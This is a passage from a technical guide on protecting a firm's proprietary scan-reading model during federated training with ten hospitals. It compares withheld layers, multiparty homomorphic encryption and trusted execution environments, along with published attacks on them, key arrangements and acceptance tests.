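| 2 | 9 | 90.6% | 93% |
| 5 | 6 | 89.9% | 89% |
| 8 | 3 | 78.6% | 31% |

Withholding five layers meets the limit on data exposure but gives away about nine-tenths of the owner's advantage. Withholding eight protects the model much better, but participants then run only three layers, and the limit requires six. None of these three splits protects both the model and the images.

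The firm can overlook a theft if it measures only accuracy, so it should also measure agreement, the share of new scans on which the substitute and the original give the same answer. A substitute that repeats the original's mistakes is more useful for attacking it. The test scans should reflect each hospital's real mix of cases. When Li and colleagues gave the attacker images from only two of the ten classes, its accuracy with five layers withheld fell from 90.8% to 79.3%, so a specialist clinic may be less of a threat than a general hospital.

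For offsite-tuning, the substitutes should include the tuned emulator and an emulator with newly trained layers in place of the missing ones. The test also has to cover the finished product, because hospitals that use the model through a service that returns diagnoses can combine those answers with the early layers they kept from training. In the 2023 study, an attacker who could see predictions rebuilt five withheld layers with high accuracy, using two million queries and no real images.

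The scan-reading firm may well find no split that passes, because it starts from a finished product and works with hospitals that have plenty of real scans, which puts it in a weak position. Even so, if the firm withheld layers, a hospital that carelessly leaked its training folder would leak only part of the model. A hospital that wanted the rest would have to deliberately build a substitute, which the firm's contract can explicitly forbid.

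## Keeping the parameters encrypted during training

Withholding layers worked badly for the firm because the layers hospitals could read helped them rebuild the rest. With encrypted training, the firm sends every layer in a form no hospital can read. The hospitals compute on the encrypted parameters and return encrypted updates. If only aggregation is encrypted, participants can decrypt the resulting global model, as *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Learning in IoT Systems* (2026) describes.

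### A secret key in several pieces

Multiparty homomorphic encryption, like the threshold schemes for aggregation, divides the secret key among the parties, so decryption requires all of them, or a set number of them, to cooperate. Anyone can encrypt with the common public key.

Suppose a layer has two parameters, 3 and 2, and turns two measurements from a scan into the score $3x_1 + 2x_2$. Hospitals A, B and C hold secret shares of a key, which are 12, 7 and 21. The key is their sum, 40, which nobody ever calculates. All arithmetic is modulo 1,000, so 1,022 counts as 22.

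1. The hospitals agree on a random public number, 17. Each multiplies it by minus its own share and publishes the result: −204, −119 and −357. These add up to −680, which is 320 modulo 1,000, so the public key is (320, 17).
2. To encrypt a parameter $m$, the firm picks a random number $u$ and calculates $(320u + m,\ 17u)$. With $u = 2$, the parameter 3 becomes (643, 34). With $u = 5$, the parameter 2 becomes (602, 85).
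3. Hospital A has a scan with measurements 4 and 5. It multiplies the first pair by 4 and the second by 5, and adds them to get (582, 561). This is the encrypted score, which A can't read.
4. If all three hospitals agree to decrypt the score, each multiplies 561 by its share, which gives 732, 927 and 781. Adding these to 582 gives 3,022, or 22, which is the correct score: 4 × 3 + 5 × 2.

Hospital A can train without step 4. If the score should have been 20, A subtracts the encrypted score from 20 to get an encrypted error of −2, then multiplies this by its measurements to get encrypted changes of −8 and −10. With a learning rate of 0.01, the parameters move to 2.92 and 1.90, and the score for this scan falls to 21.18. Nobody has seen any of these numbers. (The toy scheme handles only whole numbers, but real ones can scale decimals.)

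Anyone could break the toy by trying all 1,000 possible keys. Real schemes replace the numbers with polynomials that have thousands of coefficients, and add small random errors that make the key infeasible to find. If party $i$ has the share $s_i$, an encrypted value $m$ is a pair $(c_0, c_1)$ for which

$$c_0 + \sum_i s_i c_1 \approx m$$

The usual encryption scheme for neural networks is CKKS. *Bridging Local and Federated Data Normalization in Federated Learning* (2025) explains that CKKS packs many values into the "slots" of one encrypted block, or ciphertext, and calculates on them in parallel. According to the paper, the errors grow with repeated calculations and can eventually spoil the decrypted result.

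### One training step in POSEIDON

*Poseidon* (Sav, Pyrgelis and colleagues, 2020) was the first system to train neural networks this way among any number of parties. Before training, the parties agree on the layers, the learning rate and the other settings, and create their keys. One party, the root, sets the starting parameters and encrypts them. The firm could be the root and encrypt its commercial model instead of random numbers. Each update then has four stages.

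1. The root sends the encrypted parameters $W$ to every party.
2. Each party runs a batch of its own records forwards and backwards through the encrypted network, which gives it encrypted gradients. Its records stay readable to itself and never leave its machines.
3. The parties pass their encrypted gradients back towards the root, adding them up on the way.
4. The root updates the encrypted parameters. If $N$ parties have each used $b$ records, and $\nabla W_i$ is the total change that party $i$'s records call for, the update is

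$$W \leftarrow W + \frac{\eta}{bN} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla W_i$$

Hospital A only had to multiply encrypted parameters by numbers it knew, but deeper layers multiply one encrypted value by another. Each multiplication uses up part of a ciphertext's capacity, which is measured in levels. A fresh ciphertext had six levels in these experiments, so the parties often had to refresh it, a step called bootstrapping. To do this, each party adds a random mask to its part of the decryption, so together they see only a masked value. They encrypt this value again and then subtract the masks. A refresh took about 0.09 seconds with ten parties, but every key holder had to be online.

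CKKS can add and multiply but can't directly calculate a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Sav and colleagues replaced such functions with polynomials that approximate them over a limited range. They also used average pooling, which shrinks an image by averaging neighbouring values, because taking the largest value instead was six times slower under encryption.

### The 2020 results

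In their best-known test, ten parties each held part of MNIST's 60,000 handwritten digits and together trained a three-layer network of about 55,000 parameters. Training ran for 1,000 updates on ten servers in a fast local network. The table compares the encrypted model's accuracy with that of a model trained by one party alone and a model trained in the ordinary way on pooled data.

| Task | Parties | One party alone | Encrypted training | Pooled data | Training time |
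|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours, 9 features | 10 | 93.9% | 96.9% | 97.8% | 91 seconds |
| MNIST digits | 10 | 87.8% | 89.9% | 92.1% | 88 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 images, four convolutional layers | 50 | 28.0% | 61.1% | 63.6% | 185 hours |
| CIFAR-100 images, six convolutional layers | 50 | 8.2% | 41.1% | 43.6% | 1,404 hours |

The last two rows are estimates, for which Sav and colleagues extrapolated the times from single updates and simulated the accuracy without encryption. The accuracy lost to encryption is small throughout, and most of it comes from the substitute functions and from dividing the data. The obstacle is time. Training for 1,404 hours would take over eight weeks, even though the images are small, and the resulting network still misclassified most of them.

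Parties can train much faster if they accept different trust assumptions. In a three-party test on MNIST, POSEIDON took 73.1 hours, while FALCON took 0.56 hours for a network of the same size by splitting the data among three servers. With FALCON, hospitals must send out their data in pieces that no single server can read, and trust that most of the servers are honest. POSEIDON's guarantee holds even if all parties but one collude, provided they follow the protocol.

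### Costs in 2025 and 2026

Small networks have become much faster to train under encryption. *ReBoot* (2025) trained simple fully connected networks under CKKS without needing other parties to refresh the ciphertexts, and matched the accuracy of ordinary training. *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing* (Mihara, 2026) moved this kind of calculation to a graphics processor. A hundred updates of an MNIST network took under five minutes, about 49 times faster than the same program on an ordinary processor, which took nearly four hours. Ten passes over 4,800 images took 49 minutes and reached 90.35% accuracy, against 90.41% without encryption. That is about 0.06 seconds per image per pass, close to the speed POSEIDON reached with ten servers, although the networks differ.

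Training larger models under encryption is still impractical. *HADES* (2026) calls POSEIDON impractical for federated learning because it takes hours to days. *HE-OFT* (2026) works with the pretrained models RoBERTa-base (text) and ViT-B/16 (images) and finds encrypted training impractical at that scale. In its method, each participant trains alone on readable parameters, then encrypts its contribution and sends it once. The server merges the contributions, and nobody decrypts the result. This suits partners who start from a public model and want to hide what they add. But the firm's starting model is its product, and the firm would have to give participants a readable copy before the encryption began.

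### Inspecting an encrypted model

Encrypted training also prevents anyone from seeing whether the model has stopped improving or whether one hospital's poor data is damaging it. *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection* (Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a remedy. When the participants want to inspect the model, the server copies the encrypted parameters and adds random noise to the copy. All the participants cooperate to decrypt the noisy copy, while training continues from the original, which stays encrypted and free of noise. When training ends, they release a noisy copy of the final model.

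Yıldırım and colleagues tested this on handwritten characters from 188 people. They trained on data from 100 of them for 500 rounds, with five people taking part in each round. They compared the method with ordinary differentially private training, which adds noise in every round and then trains on the noisy result. At the higher noise level, the new method had a test error of 1.09, compared with 2.37 for ordinary training, and an estimated privacy loss, $\varepsilon$, of 4.32, compared with 7.26. These values of $\varepsilon$ come from simulated attacks and are not mathematical guarantees. The encryption was also simulated, because estimating privacy took 4,000 training runs.

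This would undo the firm's protection, because every inspection gives all the hospitals a readable, working model. A hospital could fine-tune its copy to repair some of the damage from the noise. It could also average several copies from late in training, when the parameters barely change. Because the noise is different each time, averaging 25 copies would cut it to about a fifth.

Sav and colleagues suggest a safer check, in which each party sets aside some records for validation. The parties calculate the encrypted model's error on these records, combine the results and decrypt only the average. They can use this average to decide when to stop training, but not to identify which party is causing a problem.

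The firm can still use the noisy copy at the end of training. Multiparty schemes can switch a ciphertext from the common key to one party's key without decrypting it, so the hospitals could let only the firm read the final model. The firm shouldn't generate the noise, because it could then subtract that noise from the model. Yıldırım and colleagues suggest that every participant contribute encrypted noise if the server might collude.

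### Encrypting only some layers

The firm might save time by encrypting only the most valuable layers. Mazzone, Everts and colleagues (2024) built such a system in *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes*. Three parties trained a three-layer digit classifier for 300 passes over just 30 images each.

| Encrypted layers | Training time | Data each party sent and received | Time per prediction |
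|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 1 minute | 0.04 GB | 0.005 seconds |
| Last | 727 hours | 981 GB | 23.5 seconds |
| Last two | 1,504 hours | 1,989 GB | 50.0 seconds |
| All three | 2,233 hours | 3,083 GB | 76.8 seconds |

These times come from an unoptimised prototype on a slower simulated network than POSEIDON's, so the ratios between them are more informative than the absolute values. Training with only the last layer encrypted takes about a third as long as training with everything encrypted. But that layer has only 210 of the model's roughly 24,000 parameters, so the parties would make training about 40,000 times slower to hide less than 1% of the model.

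Encrypting the last layer works well for protecting the training data, which was Mazzone and colleagues' goal. An attack that guesses whether an image was in the training set was right 73.2% of the time on the readable model and 54.2% with the last layer encrypted, compared with 50% for random guessing. But someone who wants to steal the model can train a new last layer, and the readable early layers make this easy, as in split learning.

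Encrypting a single middle layer is worse still. The next layer is readable and needs readable input, so the parties have to decrypt the encrypted layer's result each time. In the toy example, hospital A would learn that $4w_1 + 5w_2 = 22$. If it also tried the measurements 1 and 1 and got a score of 5, it could solve the two equations and find the parameters, 3 and 2. For a layer with 30 inputs and a constant term, only 31 suitable examples are needed to recover the parameters. Mazzone and colleagues therefore advise encrypting at least two consecutive layers, which makes the equations nonlinear, or the last layer, whose result can stay encrypted.

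Another suggestion is to train without encryption at first and encrypt layers only once attacks on the training data start to work. In one test, this made training four times faster than with full encryption. This approach would be a mistake for a firm protecting a proprietary model, because the first unencrypted round would give participants the model.

### The architecture, and predictions without release

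Full encryption does not hide the model's architecture, because every party has to know the layers, their sizes and the substitute activation functions to carry out the calculation.

The parameters are also protected only until someone decrypts them for ordinary use. If each hospital receives a readable copy of the finished model, it can copy the model as easily as in ordinary federated averaging. POSEIDON avoids this by keeping the model encrypted during prediction. A hospital encrypts a scan with the common key, and any party can run it through the encrypted model. All the key holders then cooperate to switch the encrypted answer to the hospital's own key, so only that hospital can read it. One MNIST prediction took 0.38 seconds, and the estimate for the larger CIFAR-10 network was about 14 seconds. The need for cooperation may be a bigger problem than the delay, because the other hospitals'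 systems would have to respond whenever one hospital wanted to read a scan, even at night.

If the firm alone decrypts the finished model, it can run the model unencrypted on its own server and send back predictions. Encryption can still hide the patients' data from the firm. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Vision Transformer Learning Leveraging Lightweight Homomorphic Encryption in Medical AI* (2025) describes a server that applies an unencrypted classifier to encrypted summaries of tissue images from three participants, and never returns the classifier. Each summary has only 768 numbers, and encrypting them took up about 6.5% of each participant's training time. But the participants need an unencrypted copy of the network that produces the summaries, so this method hides only the classifier from them.

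A thief can also use a model's predictions to train a substitute, even if the model is encrypted. Sav and colleagues' guarantee does not cover this attack, but they suggest limiting the number of queries or adding noise to the answers. *HE-OFT* reveals less by calculating the most likely class under encryption and returning that label without the scores.

### Who should have the key

Multiparty encryption protects the firm only if the hospitals can't assemble the key without it. The table compares some options for the ten-hospital example.

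| Who has the secret key | Who can decrypt the model | If one share or key is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Every hospital has the same complete key | Any hospital | The others can still decrypt |
| The firm alone | The firm, which can also decrypt any hospital's update it receives | Nobody can decrypt |
| Ten hospitals, all needed | The ten hospitals together, without the firm | Nobody can decrypt |
| Ten hospitals and the firm, all needed | All eleven together | Nobody can decrypt |
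| Ten hospitals and the firm, any six needed | Any six, even without the firm | The others can continue |
| The firm and any six hospitals | The firm with six hospitals | The others can continue, unless it was the firm's share |

The first option doesn't help the firm. Requiring all eleven shares is the strictest choice. Even if all ten hospitals collude, they can't decrypt the model without the firm, and the firm can't read an update unless every hospital helps. But if one hospital goes offline, training stops at the next refresh, and if a hospital permanently loses its share, nobody can decrypt the trained model.

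The last option is a good compromise. The scheme that Mazzone and colleagues used needs every share to decrypt, but they note that it is easy to change so that a chosen number is enough. The firm should make its own share compulsory and back it up securely. It should also keep a readable copy of its starting model, so that it loses only the training if the key is lost. The contract should oblige the hospitals to switch the finished model to the firm's key, since they could otherwise refuse and demand something in return.

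### Dishonest parties and unsuitable functions

POSEIDON assumes that the parties follow the protocol, even if they collude to learn more than they should. A party that breaks the protocol could misuse the decryption step. In the toy example, hospital A could ask the others to help decrypt a score but send them (643, 34), the encrypted first parameter. Their shares of the decryption would reveal the parameter, 3. The others couldn't detect the substitution by eye, because all ciphertexts look random. Mazzone and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious participant could decrypt their hidden layers this way. Sav and colleagues suggest cryptographic proofs that each party has calculated correctly, but leave the added overhead for later work. More simply, the key holders could decrypt only results that each of them has recalculated from the same encrypted inputs, though this multiplies the computation.

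Activation functions can also fail even when every participant is honest. The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The polynomial $0.5 + 0.15x - 0.0016x^3$ stays within about 0.12 of it for inputs between −8 and 8. For an input of 20, the sigmoid is almost exactly 1, but the polynomial gives −9.3. An unusual scan could push the calculation outside the safe range and ruin an update unnoticed. Sav and colleagues reduced this risk by putting all parties' data on a common scale and choosing learning rates that kept the inputs small.

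Another encryption scheme, TFHE, can compute any function, including ReLU, by looking up its values in a table. *Neural Network Training on Encrypted Data with TFHE* (Montero, Frery and colleagues, 2024) used it to train a network of 930 parameters on 569 breast-cancer records, and one pass through the data took 2.94 hours. The data owner also has to decrypt and re-encrypt the parameters after every batch. This is harmless if a hospital is renting computing power to train its own model, but in federated learning it would reveal the firm's model to the hospital.

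### Is it feasible for the ten hospitals?

The firm can estimate how much traffic encryption would create before writing any code. Sav and colleagues' figures imply that a ciphertext that holds up to 4,096 values takes up about 0.7 MB. The firm's 25 million parameters would fill about 6,100 ciphertexts, so the 100 MB model would grow to more than 4 GB. In ordinary federated averaging, the firm sends the model 50 times. POSEIDON sends it for every batch, so 1,000 updates would create more than 8 TB of traffic to and from each hospital.

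Computation is a bigger problem. A model resembling ResNet-50 needs about 4 billion multiplications to process one ordinary-sized image, because it applies each filter at many positions, compared with about 55,000 for the MNIST network. At POSEIDON's speed per multiplication, 1,000 updates with ten scans from each hospital would take about 12 years. If Mihara's 49-fold improvement carried over in full, training would still take three months, and each hospital would have used only 10,000 scans. Better packing could shorten this, but Sav and colleagues note that the shortcut connections in ResNet designs would require changes to their method.

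An owner with a smaller model should first replace the activation functions and pooling, then train an unencrypted version on public data. This takes little effort and shows whether the changes reduce accuracy. The owner can then time one encrypted update between the real sites, multiply by the number of updates to estimate the total training time, and disconnect one site to see what happens. A small enough model could well pass these tests. In one of Sav and colleagues' tests, ten parties trained a two-layer network on 30,000 credit-card records with 23 features each in under nine minutes. The firm could train a network of that size to turn a few measurements from each scan into a diagnosis, but it could not train the network that processes the scans themselves this way.

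## Training inside trusted hardware at each site

Encrypted training was too slow for the scan-reading network because it did every multiplication on encrypted numbers. A trusted execution environment (TEE) at each hospital avoids most of that slowdown. The hospital's processor decrypts the parameters internally, calculates with them at close to normal speed, and encrypts whatever it writes back to memory. The hospital's administrators should see only encrypted data, even though the hospital owns the machine. These TEEs hide the firm's model from the hospitals, which a TEE at the aggregator does not do.

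### Enclaves, confidential virtual machines and attestation

Older TEEs, such as Intel's SGX, protect a single program in a region of memory called an enclave. *SECFL* (Quoc and Fetzer, 2021) runs both local training and aggregation in enclaves. It encrypts the training code, and a policy manager releases the key only after checking what each enclave is running. But the first enclaves had little memory, couldn't use graphics processors and often required changes to existing programs.

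AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The hypervisor, the host software that runs virtual machines, can start and stop a confidential virtual machine but isn't supposed to be able to read its memory. NVIDIA's H100 and Blackwell graphics processors extend this protection to the hardware that does most of the training. However, TDX requires trust in the virtual machine's operating system, applications and administrators, while SGX requires trust only in the enclave (Casella, 2025, *A performance analysis of VM-based Trusted Execution Environments for Confidential Federated Learning*).

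Before the firm releases its model, it needs evidence of what the hospital's machine is running. As the virtual machine starts, the hardware calculates a measurement $m$ of the startup code with a hash function $H$, which turns any input into a number of fixed length:

$$m = H(\text{firmware, kernel, initial files, boot settings})$$

Changing one character of the input produces a different measurement $m$. The processor signs $m$ with a key that traces back to its manufacturer. A key service checks the signature, compares $m$ with the value the firm expects, and releases the decryption key only if they match.

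### Starting a locked machine at a hospital

NVIDIA's *IP Protection Security Architecture with FLARE and Confidential Computing* applies this to federated learning. The design uses AMD processors and NVIDIA graphics processors on the participant's premises. According to NVIDIA's *FLARE Confidential Federated AI*, the design is still a technical preview, and support for Intel TDX will follow. In FLARE, a project administrator approves the participants and prepares their software. If the firm takes this role, the process is as follows.

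1. The firm builds a virtual machine on a computer it trusts, and puts the model, the training program and everything the program needs inside. It removes all administrator accounts and disables logins, remote access and the console.
2. The firm encrypts the main disk partition. It gives the key to the key service, along with the measurement it expects, and sends the hospital the disk image, a file that contains the whole machine.
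3. The hospital's IT administrator copies the image to a suitable server, attaches the scans and runs the start script.
4. The processor measures the virtual firmware, the kernel (the core of the operating system), the boot settings and the initial files. These files include InitApp, a small program that runs before anything secret is readable.
5. InitApp sends the signed measurement to the key service.
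6. If the measurement is correct, the key service releases the key and the machine unlocks its disk.
7. The machine attests the processor again, this time together with the graphics processor. If both pass, training starts.
8. The hospital's machine and the FLARE server verify each other's attestation, and repeat the check periodically while training runs.

If a hospital alters the kernel or InitApp, the measurement changes, so the hospital gets no key. Without those alterations, the machine works, but the hospital can't log in to it. The firm doesn't have to measure the whole disk image, because the hospital can't read or usefully change an encrypted disk.

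Two details in step 4 are easy to get wrong. SEV-SNP measures only the virtual firmware by default, so the start script has to switch on an option that adds the kernel, initial files and boot settings to the measurement. InitApp must also be among the initial files. If it were on another partition, the hardware wouldn't measure it, and a hospital might substitute a program that asked for the key and kept it.

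### Logs, checkpoints and network connections

The hospital needs to supply data and find out why a connection has failed, so some of the storage stays readable.

| Storage | Contents | Can the hospital read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Main partition | Operating system, training program, model | No, it is encrypted |
| Temporary files | Working files, held in protected memory | No |
| Boot log | Messages from startup, including the measurement | Yes |
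| Application log | Messages from FLARE | Yes, even after shutdown |
| Site configuration | The hospital's own settings | Yes, and it can change them before startup |
| Training data | Scans | Yes |

A checkpoint is a copy of the model that the training program saves so that it can resume after a crash. A checkpoint saved to the main partition is encrypted, but the hospital could copy one saved to the data drive. NVIDIA's example configuration shares the hospital's data folder with both read and write permission, so one wrong file path in the training program could give the hospital a copy of the model. Sharing the folder as read-only would prevent this.

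Unlike encrypted training, this design can also hide the architecture, because the training code stays on the encrypted disk. But an error message that includes a tensor's shape would reveal part of the architecture in the readable log.

A firewall blocks all connections except those with approved services, such as the FLARE server, the attestation service and possibly an experiment-tracking service. Tracking services can often store model files as well as accuracy charts, so the firm should run that service itself or leave it out. Only the project administrator can download the global model, and a hospital can't override this rule.

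The hospital may later also run the finished model in a locked machine. If the firm limits the number of queries to hinder distillation, it should keep the count on its own server, because a hospital might reset a local counter by restoring an older copy of the disk.

### Why a confidential virtual machine alone is insufficient

If the firm skipped most of this and copied its model into a standard confidential virtual machine that the hospital had set up, the hospital's administrator could log in and copy the model, even though the memory would be encrypted and attestation would succeed.

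*Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (Chen, Dethise and colleagues, 2024) explains why attestation wouldn't reveal the problem. The attestation report typically covers only what is in memory at startup, usually the virtual firmware, so the machine's owner can later install or replace software without changing the report. A hospital could swap the training program for one that writes the model to an ordinary disk, and the TEE would protect that program just as well as the original.

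NVIDIA also offers FLARE on Microsoft's Azure cloud, but that option protects aggregation among participants who may see the training code and architecture. If participants must not see the model, NVIDIA recommends the on-premises design. It specifies TEEs on all nodes to prevent model theft, because any hospital without one would receive a readable copy of the model.

### Trusting the builder and the key service

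FLARE's design assumes that the person who builds the image and the computer they use are fully trustworthy. A dishonest builder could leave a hidden login in the image or keep the disk key. The design also assumes that the key service is secure, but leaves protecting it to whoever runs it. Someone who broke into the key service could decrypt any image they had obtained, without attacking a TEE.

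The firm should therefore control both the build and the key service. This may require an unusual division of work. Kuo and colleagues found that the coordinator is usually the participant leading the consortium. If a hospital became FLARE's project administrator, it would build the image and could download the final model.

The design relies on a single hardware check at startup, then on FLARE's periodic checks once training begins. These checks can confirm that the approved software is running, but not that it is free of bugs. If an outsider exploits a flaw to take control of the training program, the TEE won't stop them from sending out the model.

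### Protecting hospitals from the firm's code

The locked machine runs another company's program, which the hospital can't inspect. The program has access to patients' scans and an encrypted connection to the company. If the company is dishonest, the hospital's firewall won't stop it from copying out the scans, because the firewall allows connections to the company's server.

FLARE requires someone to review and approve all code before it goes into the image, and allows no other code to run. The reviewer will see the architecture and training settings, so an independent reviewer bound by a confidentiality agreement could check the code for all ten hospitals. The reviewer should also supervise the build, because the boot measurement doesn't cover the whole disk and so doesn't by itself prove that the encrypted disk contains the approved code.

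Chen, Dethise and colleagues built CITADEL++, which removes the need to inspect the firm's code. The hospitals and the firm encrypt their data, model and code and upload them to a cloud. A key service, itself in a TEE, releases the keys only to components that run the correct service code, which is public. The attestation report covers this service code too, so hospitals can verify that code.

CITADEL++ runs the firm's secret code in a sandbox. For each training step, it starts a new process with a clean file system, gives the process only the records for that step, and lets it communicate only with the service code. As a result, the firm's code can't save scans for later or send them anywhere.

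The training code still has to return gradients, and malicious code could hide patient data in them. CITADEL++ therefore limits their size and adds masks before passing them on, as in secure aggregation, except that these masks don't cancel completely. If three hospitals have updates of 4, 7 and 1, and masks of 35.2, −51.6 and 17.3, the component that updates the model receives 39.2, −44.6 and 18.3, which add up to 12.9 instead of 12. The extra 0.9 is the noise that provides differential privacy. A hospital's patients keep this protection even if the firm colludes with all the other hospitals.

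The noise reduces accuracy. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of training works poorly for larger models unless they are pretrained, so they fine-tuned a pretrained language model, RoBERTa-base. The firm also starts from a trained model, so the method might suit it. The key service also protects the hospitals by discarding their keys once it has passed them to the training components, so the firm can't run another training session on the same scans without asking them.

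### The effect on training time

Casella trained two image networks with OpenFL, using one aggregator and three participants for 100 rounds. The TDX servers each had two 64-core Intel Xeon Platinum 8592 processors. The SGX results came from an earlier study on older servers with two 40-core Platinum 8380 processors, so only the slowdowns can be compared, not the absolute times. The protected times include the time added by TLS.

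| Model and images | TDX: unprotected → protected | Slowdown | SGX: unprotected → protected | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, MNIST | 60 → 68 min | 13% | 115 → 222 min | 93% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 70 → 86 min | 23% | 121 → 233 min | 93% |
| MobileNetV3-Small, MNIST | 53 → 78 min | 47% | 100 → 173 min | 73% |
| MobileNetV3-Small, CIFAR-100 | 58 → 72 min | 24% | 89 → 175 min | 97% |

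MobileNetV3-Small has fewer parameters than ResNet-18 (1.5 million versus 11.2 million) but about three times as many layers. Casella suggests that the extra layers may explain why MobileNetV3-Small slowed down more, since OpenFL requests the model one layer at a time.

These tests used no graphics processors. Chen and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base on an H100 graphics processor in its protected mode, which calculated gradients in 93.9% less time than 12 virtual processor cores. They didn't compare it with an unprotected H100, so this result doesn't measure how much the protected mode slows the H100.

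With 64 examples per batch, the sandbox in CITADEL++ increased training time by 44.3% for a three-layer digit-recognition network, 8.8% for a six-layer image network and 3.6% for RoBERTa-base. The fixed work of starting a sandbox adds proportionally less to the training time of larger models because they spend longer on calculation.

If training the firm's network slowed down as much as in the worst TDX result, a month of training would take about six weeks. The hardware may cost more than the extra training time, since FLARE's design needs recent AMD servers and an H100 or Blackwell card at every hospital.

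### When the suspected thief owns the server

Chip makers developed confidential virtual machines mainly for cloud computing, where a customer wants to hide data from the provider's software and staff. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) notes that the technology's threat models have always excluded physical attacks. This exclusion is reasonable if the machine is in a guarded data centre whose operator has little interest in the customer's model. In the ten-hospital federation, however, the firm distrusts the hospitals, which control the hypervisor and have physical access to the servers.

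Since autumn 2025, researchers have exploited that combination using interposers, small circuit boards that fit between a memory module and the rest of the computer. The first two attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on servers with older DDR4 memory and used devices that cost between $50 and $1,000.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended this to DDR5, the memory in current servers, for under $1,000. The attack also requires control of the operating system kernel. It takes three minutes, according to Schneier (2025) in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. The TEE.fail researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that counted as fully up to date. An attacker with such a key can sign a report that passes off an unprotected computer as a genuine TEE. The researchers also passed NVIDIA's attestation using evidence from a different computer, while their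 own workload ran unprotected. On AMD's latest servers, they extracted a secret signing key from inside a confidential virtual machine.

Forged attestation is especially bad for the firm because it would let a hospital get the model without having to find it in protected memory. The key service would send the disk key to an ordinary computer, where the hospital could decrypt the image and copy the model.

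In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) described an attack that needs control of the host and one brief visit to install a device with $159 of parts. It exploits a lack of freshness, meaning that the processor can decrypt what is in memory but can't tell whether it is the latest version. On Intel TDX, the researchers read a protected machine's memory and made a machine of their own pass attestation as a trusted one. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that they showed the memory read only in TDX's default mode. The optional stronger mode doesn't prevent the forged attestation. The researchers are publishing the board designs and software, so later attackers will need less skill.

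| Attack | Access needed | Systems affected | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap and Battering RAM (2025) | Physical access to memory | Servers with DDR4 memory | Protection of memory contents |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical access and control of the kernel | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Secrecy of memory; attestation on Intel and NVIDIA hardware |
| DDRop (2026) | One brief visit and control of the host | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Integrity of memory; on TDX, also secrecy and attestation |

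The vendors have offered the firm little help. Intel repeated in its *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD plans no mitigation for the same reason, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Chuang and colleagues report that Intel indicated an update can't change how current processors encrypt memory. SecurityWeek reported that, after Battering RAM, Intel pointed to an additional encryption feature in some Xeon processors and urged customers to protect their machines physically, which is hard for a firm whose model runs in someone else's building.

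### Attacks that need only software

Some recent attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP, which FLARE's design relies on, don't require opening the server. Fabricked, disclosed in April 2026 and described in Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*, let a malicious host read and change protected memory and forge attestation, and it worked every time. *Mior* (2026), published in September, achieved the same by a different method. In *SKYFALL*, privileged software on the host recovers data from confidential virtual machines through traces left in the processor's cache.

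A hospital's system administrator normally has the control these attacks need. Firmware updates can sometimes fix such flaws, so the firm should find out which fixes AMD has released and have the key service refuse machines without them.

The host can also learn from memory access patterns without reading the memory directly. TDXRay records which parts of memory an Intel TDX machine uses and when. In its *TDXRay* notice, AMD considers such techniques known and out of scope. Access patterns don't directly contain parameters, but they might help a hospital work out the architecture.

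A genuine attestation report may also come from the wrong place. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden. A client could verify a legitimate machine and still encrypt its data to a malicious one, because attestation showed which software was running but not where. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. The article doesn't name FLARE among the affected systems, but the firm should have someone test its key service for this flaw.

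### Choosing where the machines stand

Chuang and colleagues suggest checking that a TEE is in a secure location, or releasing secrets only to specific processors known to be in one. FLARE's sample policy for releasing the key checks the image's measurement but doesn't name a processor. Under that policy alone, someone could get the key by running the unaltered image on another genuine AMD machine, perhaps one with an interposer already installed. The firm should therefore restrict each image to one listed processor, although a hospital could still tamper with its own listed server.

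A stronger solution is to put the servers in a data centre that no hospital controls. Each hospital would upload encrypted scans, as in CITADEL++, and would have no physical access to the servers or control of the hypervisor. The data centre's staff could still attack the machines, but they have less reason to want the model. But the scans would leave the hospital, which federated learning was supposed to avoid. Hospitals that already store records in a cloud may accept this, and others will refuse.

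If the servers stay in the hospitals, the firm can ask for locked cabinets, tamper-evident seals and the right to inspect them, and the contract can forbid opening the machines. A TEE on the hospital's premises will probably protect the model from a curious administrator, a criminal who copies files from the network, or someone who finds a forgotten backup. Even with these measures, it probably won't stop a hospital that is working with a competitor and has a capable technician. But if an interposer were found in the hospital's server, the hospital would have difficulty claiming that it copied the model by accident.

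### Acceptance tests

The firm should test each site before sending it the real model. It can build the image with a dummy model of the same size, whose parameters contain a recognisable random pattern, then try to extract the pattern.

| Test | Sign of a faulty deployment |
|---|---|
| Alter InitApp or the boot settings on the host | The measurement stays the same, or the machine still gets the key |
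| Start the machine with the key service disconnected | The disk unlocks, so a key is stored somewhere on the machine |
| Turn off the graphics processor's protected mode | Training starts anyway |
| Try to log in remotely and through the console | Any login prompt appears |
| Interrupt training, shut down, and search all readable storage for the pattern | A readable checkpoint turns up |
| Read the logs after a forced error | They contain tensor names, shapes or pieces of code |
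| Record all network connections during a round | The machine contacts a destination that isn't on the list |
| Start the unaltered image on an unlisted server, then on one with outdated firmware | Either server gets the key |
| Try to download the global model with a hospital's account | The download works |

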